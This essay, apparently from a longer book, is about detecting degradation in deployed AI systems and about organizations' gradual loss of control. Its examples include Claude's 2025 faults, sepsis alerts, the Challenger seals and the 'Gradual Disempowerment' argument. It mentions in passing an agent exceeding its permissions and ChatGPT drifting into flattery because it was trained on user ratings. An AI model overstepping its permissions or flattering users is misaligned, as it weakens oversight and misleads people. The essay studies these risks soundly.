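In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three overlapping software faults had made some of Claude's answers worse that summer. The first began on August 5 and affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model. Users soon complained, but Anthropic found it hard to tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. A routine change on August 29 made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to that model.

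Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also caused different symptoms on different computer systems, so the complaints looked unrelated. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It has since promised to run more sensitive tests continually on the systems its customers use.

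### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that a number has changed, but people still have to find out why, and users, software, data and methods of measurement can all change at once. A change in how people use a chatbot can raise its rate of harmful answers even if the chatbot stays the same. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in very long conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers in 0.1 percent of short conversations and 1 percent of long ones. If long conversations grow from 5 to 15 percent of the total, the overall rate of harmful answers rises by 62 percent.

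In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the sepsis model's daily alerts rose by 43 percent as the pandemic arrived in 2020, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. No one could tell from the alerts alone whether more patients had sepsis or COVID-19 was setting off false alerts.

A system's apparent performance also depends on how people measure it. At Michigan, the new sepsis model scored 82 percent when Wong and colleagues judged it once per patient, but 72 percent when they judged every 15-minute score over the whole stay. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second could mistake the difference for a serious decline.

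Rerunning a fixed set of cases, as the insurance team could do with its first month of claims, reveals only the problems those cases cover. OpenAI's tests, for example, didn't cover flattery. Rerunning the same cases also can't show how a change in users or patients has affected the results.

To separate those effects, a company can keep a comparison group that the system doesn't touch. Suppose the insurance company has people sort a random tenth of its claims. If errors rise from 1 to 1.8 percent for the AI system and from 1 to 1.5 percent for the people, harder claims probably explain about 0.5 percentage points of the system's increase, and something about the system explains the other 0.3. But even if the team rechecked all 10,000 claims a month, it would need about 15 months of data to have a four-in-five chance of showing that a steady 0.3-point gap wasn't luck.

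The comparison group also has to stay separate from the AI system. If the people sorting claims begin to copy the system's decisions, both groups may get worse together. The company then needs a measure of success that neither group influences, such as the results of appeals to an independent body. Users' ratings of ChatGPT were a poor measure of whether it was giving good advice because OpenAI was training the model to earn them.

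Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The experts often lacked agreed baselines and reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with, and they found long-term tracking burdensome. Another open question in the report is how incident reports can capture a harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual can see it. The German gas prices fit that description, since no driver would report the loss of €1.60. The report is a useful list of unsolved problems, but it offers no tested methods for solving them.

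### Normalization of deviance

People can also measure a change correctly and then accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage the seals, but they had found such damage on flights since 1981. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded that the seals still had enough margin, and approved further flights. They came to expect the damage they had accepted. Vaughan concluded that most of the people involved followed the rules and thought they were being careful.

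The night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers looked for a link between cold and seal damage, but they compared only the flights that had damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights for comparison. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

The shuttle's record of success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. After 24 flights without a disaster, the true risk could still have been as high as 12 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. If a company has let an agent exceed its permissions 24 times without harm, the risk of harm the next time could likewise be as high as 12 percent.

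Citigroup made a similar mistake when it raised a price threshold in the turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. Such exceptions can be reasonable, and organizations accept many oddities that never hurt anyone. Vaughan knew that the case she was studying had ended in disaster, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. An organization can still ask whether it is accepting a departure because it has learned something about the cause, or only because nothing has gone wrong yet. It should also compare each new exception with the original standard, not with the previous exception.

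### Losing influence in small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, they need people less. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals, so each has a reason to give AI a little more control. People could eventually lose the ability to influence what happens to them, even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none tried to seize power.

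It could be hard to notice that people's decisions matter less if the economy is growing quickly and public services are getting better. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

One objection is that people would notice the process and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from AI could make resistance harder by using their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The cases above partly support both sides. Outsiders exposed the problems with flu estimates, gas prices and sepsis alerts, but it took them between 18 months and three years, and they had independent data to compare with.

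Another objection is that governments could tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a real danger, but Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its oil wealth, so strong institutions may matter more than the source of a government's income. However, Norway's government still relies on its people to do most of the country's work, which would not be true in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe.

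*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, an economic crisis or a public backlash could interrupt it and give people time to change course. But an interruption would help only if people could still manage without the systems they had come to rely on.

Kulveit and colleagues make a case for how this could happen but don't try to measure whether it has begun. They propose indicators such as workers' share of national income, the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These indicators mostly track how much people use AI or how much they earn. A company could let AI make nearly all its purchasing decisions and still be able to overrule any of them. Workers' share of income, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century, could also fall for reasons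 unrelated to AI.

A more direct test would check whether people can still change an outcome they dislike. Researchers could record how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, whether the officials' decision takes effect, and how long an agency can work without the system. They could also track how often policy changes after public opinion does. Industries and countries are adopting AI at different speeds, so researchers could roughly compare them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's influence should decline most where AI has replaced the most human work, even where incomes are rising. If governments in those places stayed just as responsive to the public, the argument would be much weaker.

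Yearly figures would give slow warnings. If an indicator varied randomly from year to year, a CUSUM chart set to raise one false alarm per century would take about six years to detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation, and about 15 years to detect a fall half that size. Researchers could shorten the wait by collecting figures monthly and from many industries. They would also need to start before AI does most of the work, so that they have an earlier record for comparison.
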